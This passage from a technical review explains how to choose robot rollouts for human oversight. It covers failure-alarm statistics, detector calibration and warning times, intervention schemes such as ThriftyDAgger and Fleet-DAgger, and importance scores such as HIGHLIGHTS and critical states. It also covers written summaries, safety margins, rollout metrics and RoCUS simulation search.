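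Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) question this benchmark more generally in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. They found that, on the ten long LIBERO tasks, uncertainty scores do well in the usual tests mainly by recognising *tasks* that the training demonstrations cover poorly. Within one task, chance variation in execution hides much of the difference between easier and harder starting situations. A score can therefore do well in such a test and still be little use to an operator who wants to know which of today's mug deliveries is about to go wrong.

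### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 rollouts, and a detector catches 80% of the failures but raises a false alarm in 10% of the successes. The detector catches 40 failures, misses 10, and interrupts 95 of the 950 successful rollouts. About 30% of its 135 alarms are real.

A much larger share of the same detector's alarms would be real if the robot failed more often. If 500 of the 1,000 rollouts failed, the detector would raise 450 alarms, and 400 of them would be real. Benchmarks often resemble this second case. The VLA behind the table above succeeded in only 51% of its rollouts, but a robot that fails half the time would be unlikely to be in service. Balanced accuracy is 85% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the difference.

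At a failure rate of 5%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4%, with no loss of detection, for half the alarms to be real. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but usually misses more failures too. Whether a 30% hit rate is acceptable depends on how much each call burdens the operator. Watching 135 rollouts at random would turn up about seven failures, so the alarm finds roughly six times as many for the same number of rollouts watched. But an operator who finds nothing wrong in seven calls out of ten may start to answer more slowly.

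### When calibration fails

A detector's false-alarm rate may differ from the rate an engineer chose when the robot enters new settings. *MOON* (2026), which studies simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings, set its thresholds on training scenes. In new scenes, the false-alarm rate was 13.0% instead of 10% on one benchmark and 8.0% instead of 7.5% on another. These overshoots are small, but they can be larger when the new settings differ more from the training scenes. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents a detector with limits on both missed failures and false alarms. On unseen tasks, the limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the other methods tested.

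For scores that are probabilities, calibration can also mean that the forecasts match the success rates, so about 90% of the rollouts with a 90% forecast of success should succeed. This is desirable but not enough for an alarm. Huang and colleagues included a predictor that gave every rollout the average success rate. Its calibration error was 0.017, lower than *VLAConf*'s 0.062, but it could not tell one rollout from another, so its AUROC for failures was 50%, compared with 88% for *VLAConf*.

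In *VLAConf*'s tests on a real arm, which covered 151 rollouts of three tasks, the forecasts did slightly worse on every task than always forecasting that task's overall success rate would have, though nobody knows that rate in advance. Huang and colleagues report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. In towel folding, 24 of 48 attempts succeeded and the score was 0.271, while a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. An engineer would need evidence that the forecasts separate good rollouts from bad ones on the real arm before relying on them.

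### How much warning a person gets

Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, build the uncertainty estimate into the VLA, which predicts the likely size of its own error alongside each movement. They pretrained the model on more than 20,000 hours of robot recordings, including over 1,000 hours of failures. The alarm responds to a sudden rise in predicted error and requires three threshold crossings in a row, so that a single jump doesn't set it off. They tested it on ten recorded failures from each of seven real tasks, using a threshold that gave 10% false alarms on successful validation rollouts. The alarm came 1.54 seconds before the failure began on average, compared with 0.93 seconds without the pretraining.

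A second and a half is plenty of time for an automatic stop but very little for a person to respond. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues needed longer than that for each answer, even though they were already looking at the screen. The robot would probably have to pause first and then call somebody. Lou and colleagues used the signal only for diagnosis and left recovery to future work. They also caution that the predicted error does not isolate epistemic uncertainty or certify that the robot is safe in unfamiliar conditions.

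Detectors that warn earlier tend to miss more failures or raise more false alarms. *ReAP* (2026) compared alarm times with the annotated start of each failure. With one VLA, a version of *SAFE* warned early but caught few failures, while FIPER was more accurate but warned late. With another VLA, the methods that warned earliest raised substantially more false alarms. Average warning times include only the failures that a detector catches, so a method that misses all the sudden failures can appear to warn early.

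A warning can come too early as well. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) sorted warnings about 86 unsafe events into actionable, too early, too late and missed, with the longest acceptable lead time set between one and five seconds. Too early was the most common result. A person who responds to an early warning may see a robot working normally and turn away before the trouble starts.

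General-purpose models that watch the video are also slow. The one that Park and colleagues tested took 2.3 seconds per step, compared with a thousandth of a second for *Hide-and-Seek*, and was less accurate.

### Setting the threshold by the person's time

Thresholds can also be based on how much help is available. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the supervisor sets the share of time steps at which the robot may request an intervention. If that share is 1%, each threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores in states the robot has already visited.

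*ThriftyDAgger* calls a human when either of two scores is high enough. *Novelty* is the disagreement among an ensemble's proposed actions. *Risk* is one minus the estimated chance of reaching the goal from the current state, with later success counting for less. Risk covers familiar situations where a small mistake can cause failure, such as setting an object on a shelf without disturbing its neighbours. If each score is set to flag 1% of steps, together they could flag up to 2%.

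The person hands control back when the robot's proposed action is close to their own and the risk has dropped below its median. That is a stricter condition than merely falling back under the alarm threshold, and it stops control from flickering between the two. Hoque and colleagues express the supervisor's burden as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of interventions, L the time lost in switching and I the length of an intervention. Four interventions with 10 steps of switching and 20 of work cost 120 steps. Halving the work in each brings this to 80, while halving the number of interventions brings it to 60.

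In a user study, ten people looked after three simulated robots that inserted pegs while the people played a concentration game. Compared with the next best method, the robots' performance was 80% higher and the people's performance in the game was 58% higher. The game result matters for any alarm because it measures how interruptions affect the rest of a person's work.

When a few people supervise many robots, several alarms may go off at once, so a fixed threshold is not enough. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a queue. At every step each robot gets a priority score, and a free supervisor goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score. Supervisors stay for a minimum time, and a robot with a priority of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free. The recommended version puts stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting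 stuck. Early in training, however, it leaves stuck robots waiting, because teaching is a better use of a supervisor's time than resetting a robot that will soon fail again.

The measure of success is the *return on human effort*, roughly the number of tasks the fleet completes divided by the human time it uses. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 programs acting as supervisors, this scheme achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The advantage was small in a test with four real arms pushing blocks and two remote humans. *Fleet-DAgger* suggests this is because a person may choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which makes the robot's model uncertain which one to copy and triggers unnecessary requests for help.

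### What happens after the call

Later work has applied the same idea to VLAs, often with a stronger policy in place of the human. Huang and colleagues used *VLAConf* to pick 10% of 300 simulated rollouts for a brief handover to an expert policy. Success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, while handing over a random 9% gave 89.7%. However, the program ranked the rollouts after they had finished, which a live alarm cannot do. Handing over 30% gave a lower success rate than handing over 10%, at 92.0%. Differences of a few points could be chance in a sample of this size, but interventions can also do harm.

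*MOON* measured that harm for an automatic recovery procedure. Among the runs that set off an alarm on one benchmark, the procedure rescued 43.7% of those that would have failed and broke 44.7% of those that would have succeeded. Most of the alarms were real, so the procedure produced a net gain, rescuing about 31 runs and breaking about 13 per 100 alarms. At the same rates, it would rescue about 17 runs and break about 42 in the earlier example, where most of the 135 alarms are false. For that reason, *RESCUE* (2026) argues for evaluating alarms together with the interventions they trigger, instead of by prediction alone. These results also favor calling a person, who can look at a healthy rollout and leave it alone.

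A person could respond to an alert faster with some idea of what is wrong. Keller and colleagues compute separate familiarity scores for the camera images, the instruction and the robot's own position, so an alert could show which of them is unusual. Their scores take as little as one-fiftieth of the computing time of a two-model ensemble.

### Failures that set off no alarm

On the benchmark where *MOON* tested its recovery procedure, 43.7% of failures raised no alarm. Some failures are hard to detect because the robot carries out the wrong action without hesitation. Lee and Har's score caught one such case in simulation, where the robot picked up a bowl correctly but set it down where the plate had stood during training, although the plate was now elsewhere. In a set of tasks with moved objects, where the robot succeeded only 21% of the time, no method detected failures well. Parameter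 changes reached an AUROC of 64%. FIPER's entropy reached 43%, worse than guessing, because the sampled movements tended to agree slightly more in the failures than in the successes.

Measures of familiarity make different errors. They can call a human needlessly, because an unfamiliar scene need not lead to failure, as Keller and colleagues stress. They can also miss a failure, because a robot can fumble a grasp in a familiar scene. *ThriftyDAgger*'s risk score and the learned predictors address this second problem, as long as the training data contain failures of that kind.

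None of that would help with trajectory G, the near miss with the glass jug. The robot delivered the mug, so *SAFE* would count the rollout as a success and train its detector not to raise an alarm in similar ones. *ThriftyDAgger* would estimate little risk, because the robot was always likely to reach its goal. The risk score in *Fleet-DAgger* comes closest to helping, since it estimates the chance of breaking a rule instead of missing the goal. It could raise an alarm near the jug if somebody had defined passing that close as a violation and supplied examples.

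## Showing the moments where the robot's choice matters most

In trajectory G, a turn of a few centimetres the wrong way would have smashed the glass jug, yet the disagreement score was low. Another way to select trajectories is by *importance*, which is how much the expected outcome depends on which action the robot takes, whether or not the robot is unsure. Saulières traces the idea to work by Clouse in 1996. Researchers have since used it mainly to make short summaries for people who have to choose between robots, decide whether to deploy one, or know when to take over from it.

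### What an action is worth

Most importance scores are calculated from *Q-values*, which come from reinforcement learning, a way of training robots by trial and error. After each step, the robot receives a numerical reward. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. Later rewards normally count for less. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps later contributes 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.

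Suppose the household robot earns points for delivering the mug, loses a few for delay and loses many for breaking something. In the middle of an empty room, going straight might be worth 10 points, bearing left 9.9 and bearing right 9.8, because a small detour adds only a short delay. Beside the jug, keeping to the path might be worth 10, stopping 9 and swinging the arm towards the jug −50.

In practice a neural network estimates these values from the robot's experience. Robots that learn only by copying demonstrations, as many VLAs do, have no Q-values, so someone would have to train a separate network to estimate them.

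### Two scores for importance

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average of all of them:

C(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − meanₐ Q(s, a)

They call a state *critical* if C(s) is above a chosen threshold. The average represents what would happen if the robot picked an action at random. The table shows both scores, and the gap between the best and second-best actions, for invented Q-values.

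| Situation | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 10, 9.9, 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Beside the jug | 10, 9, −50 | 60 | 20.3 | 1 |
| Empty room, with the option of dropping the mug | 10, 9.9, 9.8, −50 | 60 | 15.1 | 0.1 |
| Jug already falling | −50, −50, −50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trained robot would never drop the mug in an empty room, but having the option raises the best-minus-worst score there from 0.2 to 60, as high as it is beside the jug. Since the robot could drop the mug at any point, every moment of the delivery would look equally important. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness and note that their score may make little sense when there are many possible actions.

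The more actions there are, the less a single absurd one affects the average. Huang and colleagues divided a simulated car's steering into 200 angles. If 199 of them were worth 10 and one was worth −50, best minus average would be only 0.3, while best minus worst would still be 60. If only one angle avoided a crash and was worth 10, while the rest were worth −50, both scores would be about 60.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses the gap in value between the best and second-best actions in the game Pac-Man. Absurd actions don't affect this gap, but it is zero whenever there are two equally good ways to avoid a disaster. It would also be of little use for steering, because the second-best angle is usually right next to the best one and nearly as good.

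None of the three scores measures how bad a situation is. Once the jug is falling and no action can save it, the importance is zero. A summary based on importance shows the last moment when the robot could have changed the outcome, so the clip has to continue past that moment for the viewer to see what happened.

### Moments when the policy is most decided

Huang and colleagues also describe a version that needs no Q-values and treats a state as critical if the policy's action probabilities have low entropy. A policy that chooses among three actions with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of 0.16 bits, while one that gives each action a third has 1.58 bits. Uncertainty sampling selects high-entropy states to get human labels where the robot is undecided, whereas the critical-states rule selects low-entropy states to show a person what the robot has firmly learned to do. The rule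 can therefore show a confident error that uncertainty sampling would skip, though the viewer still has to recognise it as an error.

Low entropy indicates importance only if the policy has a reason to be undecided elsewhere. Ordinary training can produce a policy that almost always picks the same action in a given state, even when the choice hardly matters, and then every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues avoided this with *maximum-entropy* training, in which the policy maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly:

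expected total of (reward + α × entropy)

The number α sets the size of the bonus. The policy learns to vary its actions where doing so loses little reward and to act purposefully where it would lose a lot. A robot trained by imitation has no such bonus, so it may strongly favour one action only because its demonstrators always took it.

Even with this training, Huang and colleagues found the Q-value version more reliable, because a policy can collect the bonus without varying its behaviour. For example, if a car treats any steering command below −1 as −1, a policy can spread its commands randomly between −1 and −5, but the car will still turn fully to one side every time.

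### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

HIGHLIGHTS turns scores for single states into a handful of clips. The numbers below are those from Amir and Amir's experiments.

1. A program runs the policy in simulation, 50 times in all.
2. At every step it computes the best-minus-worst score from the policy's own Q-values.
3. It keeps a list of five moments. While the list has room, any new moment can enter. Once the list is full, a new moment enters only if its score beats the lowest on the list, which then drops out.
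4. It saves the states around each chosen moment, so that the viewer can follow what is going on. Each clip has 40 states, of which 29 come before the important one and 10 after it.
5. After adding a moment, it waits about 50 states before it considers another, which keeps the clips from overlapping.

This produces 200 states of behaviour from 50 complete runs. Because of the waiting period, the program can miss the more important of two nearby moments. If a moment with a score of 3 enters the list, the program skips one with a score of 8 that follows twenty steps later. Amir and Amir chose to select moments as the simulation runs because this takes less time and memory. A program that first stored all the runs could start from the highest score and enforce the gaps around it.

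### Choosing between Pac-Man players

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three computer players of Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze, eating pellets for points and avoiding ghosts, which it can eat for a short time after eating a power pellet. At most four moves are possible at any point, which limits the problem of absurd actions. The three players had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, so there was a correct answer to which was better.

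Forty people recruited online watched summaries of two players side by side and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. Every participant compared all three pairs of players under three ways of selecting clips: HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, and the first clips from each player's games. The last method imitates a person who watches from the beginning until time runs out. Every summary had five clips, and none showed the score.

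Participants chose the better player more often with HIGHLIGHTS. The *odds* of a correct choice are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. With HIGHLIGHTS, these odds were 12.09 times those with the first clips and 2.38 times those with random clips. If someone would otherwise be right half the time, these ratios would raise that to 92% and 70%, respectively.

The large advantage over the first clips appeared for all three pairs. The first clips were especially misleading when participants compared the weakest player with the strongest, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir suspect that the strongest player took more risks early in the game. One participant expected its "risky turns" to end its game first. This result is a useful warning for buyers, because watching a robot from the start until time runs out is an obvious way to judge it.

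The advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair of players trained for 400 and 2,000 games, although a second experiment found it for all three pairs. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weakest players were hard to tell apart whichever clips were shown, while the weakest and strongest differed so much that random clips were enough.

On the pair where participants chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, they were no more confident in their choices. Amir and Amir say this is likely because people who see a short summary don't know what it leaves out. Asking viewers whether they have seen enough is therefore a poor way to decide how much to show them.

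Participants also rated HIGHLIGHTS as more helpful, but the preference was significant only for the strongest player. That player's HIGHLIGHTS clips showed it luring ghosts towards a power pellet and then eating them, a skill that the first clips never showed and random clips showed only sometimes. The weaker players had fewer skills to show. Their Q-values were probably also less accurate, which would have made HIGHLIGHTS choose worse clips.

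In two later studies, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* asked people what different agents valued most, for example speed or staying in the right-hand lane. Clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS helped participants judge Pac-Man players but did not clearly help with simulated cars on a motorway. Bars that split each action's Q-value into its sources, such as reward for speed and reward for changing lanes, helped more than the choice of clips did. Where two agents' priorities differed only slightly, participants did best with both the bars and HIGHLIGHTS clips. For viewers who need to know what a robot is trying to achieve, adding such bars may therefore help more than choosing better clips.

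A summary of important moments also doesn't show how often they occur. Participants sometimes based their choice on a single event, such as the player nearly being cornered. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is.

### Critical states and the decision to take over

Huang and colleagues wanted people to trust a robot neither more nor less than it deserved. They assume that a viewer knows the task and has a rough idea of which states are critical. By watching what the robot does in the states it treats as critical, the viewer may notice three kinds of error. The robot may take the wrong action in a critical state, treat a state as critical when its choice of action there matters little, or fail to treat a critical state as critical. For example, if a self-driving car treats encounters with pedestrians as critical at crossings but not elsewhere on the road, a passenger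 should be ready to brake for pedestrians away from crossings.

The first study tested whether people draw these conclusions. Its 72 participants considered policies for Pong, a simple video game in which each player moves a paddle to hit a ball back. A state is critical when the ball has almost reached the robot's paddle. Five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers assembled by hand. One set was correct, one contained a wrong action, one lacked a critical state, and two contained spurious states, one of them milder. A sixth group read only that the policy won 95% of the time. Participants then rated the policy and said whether they would take control in each of six states.

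People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy much less than people who saw the correct set, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help. Missing and spurious critical states did not significantly change any of these ratings. People who saw such sets took control more often in the two truly critical states, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.11). Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. With about a dozen people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Almost half of those who saw only correct behaviour would still have taken control in a critical state where the policy didn't need help.

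The second study used two trained driving policies instead of hand-made examples. Each steered a simulated car past slower traffic on a motorway. The better policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 time steps, while the worse had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640. The crash rates were close because the car could steer but not brake, which made some crashes unavoidable. But the worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had learned to handle.

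Huang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the 10% of states with the highest best-minus-average scores. They sorted these 1,000 states into ten groups by similarity and showed how the policy acted in the most critical state of each group. Sixty participants judged both policies. A third saw critical states, a third saw randomly chosen states and a third watched a one-minute drive.

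People who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one, averaged over seven critical test situations. The other two groups showed no such difference. The critical-states group also favoured the better policy on most of the trust ratings, but the difference was significant only on a question that the other groups weren't asked, about how far they agreed with the policy's choice of critical states.

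The difference in people's decisions to take control is the best evidence that critical states help with supervision, because a supervisor would face the same decision. However, part of the difference may come from the variety of the ten clips rather than their importance, since the researchers had grouped the states to avoid repetition. People who saw critical states were also more willing to leave both policies in control. Some of that extra trust in a policy that fails in simple traffic was probably misplaced.

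### Scoring a whole trajectory

Showing complete trajectories instead of clips requires combining the scores of many states. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) average the best-minus-worst score over all steps. They tested this on recordings collected throughout training, which mixed good and bad runs, hoping to find the best ones to explain. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft has to land gently within 1,000 steps. The five top-ranked trajectories all ran to that limit without landing properly, with an average reward of about 117. Long hovering may have scored well because a craft in the air can nearly always crash.

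Clifford F and colleagues then multiplied each state's score by an estimate of how close the craft was to its goal. The new top five runs averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207, which is typical of a successful landing. On a simpler task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, the change made little difference. The new score favours runs that went well, so it suits someone who wants to see the robot at its best but would serve an auditor badly. The paper reports no test with human viewers.

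Averaging also hides brief dangers. Suppose the robot in trajectory G takes ten steps a second for 24 seconds, and each step has an importance of 60 during the one second beside the jug and 0.2 the rest of the time. The average is (10 × 60 + 230 × 0.2) / 240 = 2.7, so a trajectory with a steady importance of 3 would rank above it. Ranking trajectories by their highest single score, which is closer to what HIGHLIGHTS does, would put trajectory G first.

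### Clips or a written summary

Even with well-chosen clips, the viewer has to work out the general pattern of behaviour. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write the pattern down. A program described every observation and action from 50 runs in words, and GPT-4 Turbo, which much stronger models have since overtaken, wrote ten summaries of the descriptions. Another program then picked a moderately typical summary, to avoid text that was too vague or too specific.

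The comparison used three agents in a small grid world where the task is to find a key and open a door. One headed efficiently for its goal, one could see only nearby squares and one acted at random. The clips came from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of HIGHLIGHTS that also avoids similar moments, with 20 highlights per agent. The 192 participants who remained after exclusions watched two minutes of an agent's behaviour, then rated the clips and the written summaries. The written summaries scored higher on every measure, including clarity and completeness, and 75.5% of participants thought them better for understanding the agent.

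Next, participants had to match a summary to one of three short videos of different agents. Half were given a text summary and half were given clips. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose correctly for any of the three agents, though text readers were significantly more confident with the short-sighted agent. As in the Pac-Man experiment, people's satisfaction with a summary is a poor guide to how well they can use it.

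Some participants liked the text because it explained *why* the agent acted. But the language model was given only descriptions of what the agent observed and did, so its explanations were guesses from behaviour. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked the summaries against videos. On average, the summaries covered 81% of the points the students had made themselves, and the students judged 82% of the summaries' points correct, with half marks for partial matches. None of the students accepted a statement that one agent often checked for walls. The published example also gives the number of runs as 70, but the researchers collected 50. The 70 probably came from the limit of 70 steps per run.

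Unlike clips of the most important moments, a written summary can state frequencies, such as how many steps a task usually takes. But its accuracy depends on the descriptions it starts from, which are easy to produce for a grid of labelled squares and much harder for video of a real kitchen. Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching a clip to each pattern in the text so the viewer can check it.

### When the robot is wrong about what matters

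All the importance scores above rely on the robot's own estimates, which are inaccurate if the robot is badly trained. If the household robot has never broken anything, its network may value the three actions beside the jug at 10, 9.9 and 9.8, although the last is really worth −50. The best-minus-worst score is then 0.2 instead of 60, and the moment stays out of the summary. Importance scores are therefore least likely to select the dangers that the robot has not learned about, which are the ones a viewer most needs to see.

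Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, checked such scores against a measured loss. For a moment t, they compared the reward an agent earns by following its policy with what it earns if its next n actions are random:

c(t, n) = expected reward under the policy − expected reward with n random actions from t

They estimated the loss by replaying the same moment many times in a simulator. This is far too slow for a live alarm, but it is practical for choosing recordings afterwards if a good simulator exists.

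The agents played Pong and Beamrider, in which the player shoots at approaching enemies. For one Beamrider agent, Grushin and colleagues used the best-minus-worst Q-value score. In 22% of the cases where the agent was destroyed, the score one step earlier was in the top 5% of all scores. For a second agent, they used the gap between the largest and smallest log-probabilities in its policy, and the figure was 47%. A score unrelated to danger would give about 5%, so both were informative. But a person who watched only the top 5% of moments would still have missed more than half of each agent's fatal moments. The two figures don't show which score is better, because the agents had trained in different ways.

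Good performance doesn't guarantee good importance scores either. One Pong agent won almost every point, but its importance scores were apparently too low at some moments when random actions would have hurt its performance.

The measured loss can also miss moments the viewer should see. If a robot is about to make a fatal mistake, random actions may do no worse than its policy, which would make the measured loss small. Comparing the robot's policy with a perfect one would solve this, but the engineers don't have a perfect policy.

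Raw importance scores are also hard to interpret, so Grushin and colleagues convert them into *safety margins*. A margin is the number of random actions an agent can take while its expected loss stays, with about 95% confidence, within a limit the user sets. With a limit of one unit of reward, the second Beamrider agent had an average margin of about nine actions. One step before the agent was destroyed, its margin was about two and a half. An engineer could use these margins to decide which recordings to watch, although Grushin and colleagues did not test them with human viewers.

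In the Pong study with human participants, leaving out a critical state did not significantly lower anyone's trust. This gives little support to one defence of the robot's own scores, that a viewer who knows the task will notice what is missing from the summary. Noticing that something is absent from ten clips is harder than seeing a robot do something wrong in one of them. Huang and colleagues count this burden on the viewer as the main drawback of their method.

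Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, so that one agent's mistake matters less. This could work if the agents have had different experiences. But if none of them has ever broken a jug, they will all underestimate the danger, just as an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. Looking for states where two policies choose different actions has the same limitation.

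Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* that critical states from training runs may also reveal little about how a robot behaves in new conditions. In their study, a robot in a small grid of rooms always started in one room during training and in another during the test. Online participants saw ten training trajectories and then tried to predict the robot's behaviour from the new room. One group saw random trajectories, another saw those with the lowest-entropy states, and a third saw trajectories in which a second policy had first led the robot to unusual places. The third group did better than the other two on one of the two prediction tasks.

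If the designers penalized breaking the jug and the robot has learned this, importance scores can find the near miss in trajectory G that disagreement did not flag. But if the reward counts only delivered mugs and speed, a robot can smash the jug, carry on and still get nearly the full reward. Every action beside the jug would then have a Q-value of about 10, so the moment's importance would be close to zero even if the robot's Q-values were perfectly accurate.

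## Selecting by what happened: time, clearance, contact and failure

The arm in trajectory G passed 4 cm from a glass jug. A program can compute that distance from the recorded positions without using the robot's predictions or reward function. Selecting by lowest clearance picks G, H and F from the invented pool, so the near miss that selecting by disagreement left out now comes first. Rollout metrics can be computed only after a rollout ends, so they can't predict a failure. But computing them doesn't require access to the policy, so a buyer or regulator can use them on a robot whose maker keeps its software secret.

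### Seven common metrics

Suppose a robot records its state every Δt seconds. At step t, let xₜ be the position of its gripper, dₜ the shortest distance between the robot and any obstacle, and Fₜ the contact force.

| Metric | Formula | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 if the goal condition holds at the end, otherwise 0 | Everything that happened on the way |
| Time to completion | Steps until the goal condition holds × Δt | Haste near fragile things |
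| Path length | Sum of ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖ over all steps | Movement of the elbow while the gripper is still |
| Clearance | Smallest dₜ | How fast the robot was moving at that distance |
| Time to collision | Smallest dₜ × Δt / (dₜ − dₜ₊₁), over steps in which the distance shrinks | A robot that stays close without approaching |
| Peak force | Largest ‖Fₜ‖ | Moderate pressure that lasts too long |
| Jerk | Average of ‖xₜ₊₃ − 3xₜ₊₂ + 3xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖ / Δt³ | One jolt in a long, smooth run |

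A failed rollout has no completion time. The pool lists 60 seconds for H, but that is only the time limit. If the clock stopped whenever a rollout ended, a robot that dropped the mug after five seconds would rank as the fastest.

Time to collision combines distance with speed. For an arm that passes a small object in a straight line at constant speed, the smallest time to collision is twice the clearance divided by the speed. With a clearance of 4 cm, that is 0.4 seconds at 20 cm per second and 0.1 seconds at 80 cm per second.

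Papers also use the same name for different calculations. *RoCUS* defines obstacle clearance as the average distance to the nearest obstacle along the path. If the arm in trajectory G stayed 4 cm from the jug for a twentieth of its path and 40 cm from everything for the rest, its average would be 38.2 cm, which would barely reflect the near miss. Because fast collisions usually do more damage, the paper has a separate metric for speed near obstacles. It averages speed along the path, weighting each stretch by the inverse of its distance to the nearest obstacle.

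Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is very sensitive to measurement noise because the formula divides by the cube of the time between recordings. At 20 recordings per second, a 1 mm error in a single position can shift one of the jerk values being averaged by 24 metres per second cubed. By comparison, a smooth half-metre reach that takes two seconds has a peak jerk of about 4 metres per second cubed. Engineers therefore usually smooth the recorded positions first, but this can also remove a real jolt.

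*RoCUS* separates behaviour that a controller's objective rewards (often success, completion time or energy use) from behaviour that emerges without being rewarded (often smoothness or distance from obstacles). Metrics of emergent behaviour are probably more likely to surprise an engineer, because the objective does not constrain them.

### Extremes and thresholds

The simplest way to use a metric is to rank the pool and show the extremes, but this works only with the right metric. Ranking by longest time selects H, F and E but leaves out G, which had a near miss and took 24 seconds, one second more than the uneventful D.

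Ranking also selects the full number of trajectories even when nothing went wrong. If the pool held only A, B, C and D, the three lowest clearances would be 35, 38 and 40 cm. A viewer told only that these were the closest passes might mistake them for near misses.

A threshold avoids this. A rule that shows every trajectory with a clearance below 10 cm selects only G, and if it selected nothing, the auditor would know that no recorded rollout came that close. But the number of trajectories that will qualify isn't known in advance. A threshold of 36 cm selects five, two more than the budget allows.

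Trajectories can also be ranked by how far they fall on either side of the threshold. Wan and colleagues describe this for rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Each trajectory gets a *satisfaction margin*, which is positive if the trajectory obeys the rule and negative if it doesn't. For the rule "always stay at least 10 cm from every obstacle", G has a margin of −6 cm and H has a margin of +15 cm. Such rules can also cover order and timing, such as requiring that the gripper not open before the mug is over the shelf.

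With any of these methods, the selection depends on the size of the pool. *RoCUS* gives the example of a self-driving car that swerves most for farm animals, less for pedestrians and least for dangling branches. In a small pool with no farm animals, the worst cases are the pedestrian and the branch. In a very large pool, all the selected cases involve farm animals, and a viewer in New York learns nothing about how the car responds to people who step off the kerb. In the paper's test with a simulated robot, ranking more rollouts for the same number of places made the selected trajectories more extreme and more alike.

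### Searching for situations that produce a chosen value

*RoCUS* runs the controller in a simulator and searches for situations that are likely to occur in use and that produce a chosen behaviour, rather than selecting from a fixed pool.

An engineer first defines a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every situation the robot might meet. In the paper's navigation test, a point-sized robot crosses a square arena from one corner to the opposite corner, and the prior scatters 15 obstacle points at random over the middle. The engineer then chooses a metric b and a target value b\*, such as an average clearance of zero.

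Hardly any situation produces exactly the target value, so the method also accepts near matches. It gives each situation the weight

w = prior probability × exp(−(b − b\*)² / 2σ²)

and samples situations in proportion to their weights. Statisticians call the resulting distribution the *posterior*. The number σ sets how near a match must be. Instead of choosing σ directly, the engineer picks a share α, say 5%, and the program finds the σ for which 5% of ordinary rollouts fall within √3 × σ of the target. The setting then means the same in centimetres as in metres.

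Sometimes the engineer wants the highest possible value rather than a particular target. The program then calculates how many standard deviations z a rollout lies above the average, converts this to 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and uses 1 as the target. A rollout one standard deviation above the average gets 0.73, one three above gets 0.95 and one five above gets 0.99. When z is already large, increasing it further adds little weight, so the likelihood of the situation matters more.

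Every weight requires a rollout, so the program can't compute them all. It uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits situations in proportion to their weights. The walk starts anywhere. At each step, the program moves the obstacles slightly, runs the controller and compares the new weight with the old one. If the new weight is higher, the walk moves to the new situation. If it is lower, the walk moves with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old, and otherwise counts the old situation again. (The full rule includes a correction for changes that are likelier in one direction than in the other.)

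Suppose an engineer searches for low clearance with a target of 0 and a σ of 10 cm. The walk's current situation has a clearance of 20 cm, so the exponential term is e⁻² = 0.14. A small change to the room reduces the clearance to 10 cm and raises the term to e⁻⁰·⁵ = 0.61, about 4.5 times as high. Whether the walk moves depends on this ratio multiplied by how likely the new room is relative to the old one. If the new room is equally likely, or even half as likely, the result is above 2 and the walk moves. If the new room is a hundred times less likely, the result is 0.045, and the walk moves there less than 5% of the time. The samples therefore tend to be close passes in ordinary rooms.

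The researchers took 10,000 steps for each analysis and discarded the first 5,000 so that the starting point would not affect the results. This took one to three hours on a consumer-grade computer. An engineer could also target a less extreme outcome, such as a delivery time of 25 seconds, and see what kinds of room produce it, which may help a future owner more than a list of the worst cases.

### What the search revealed about the controllers

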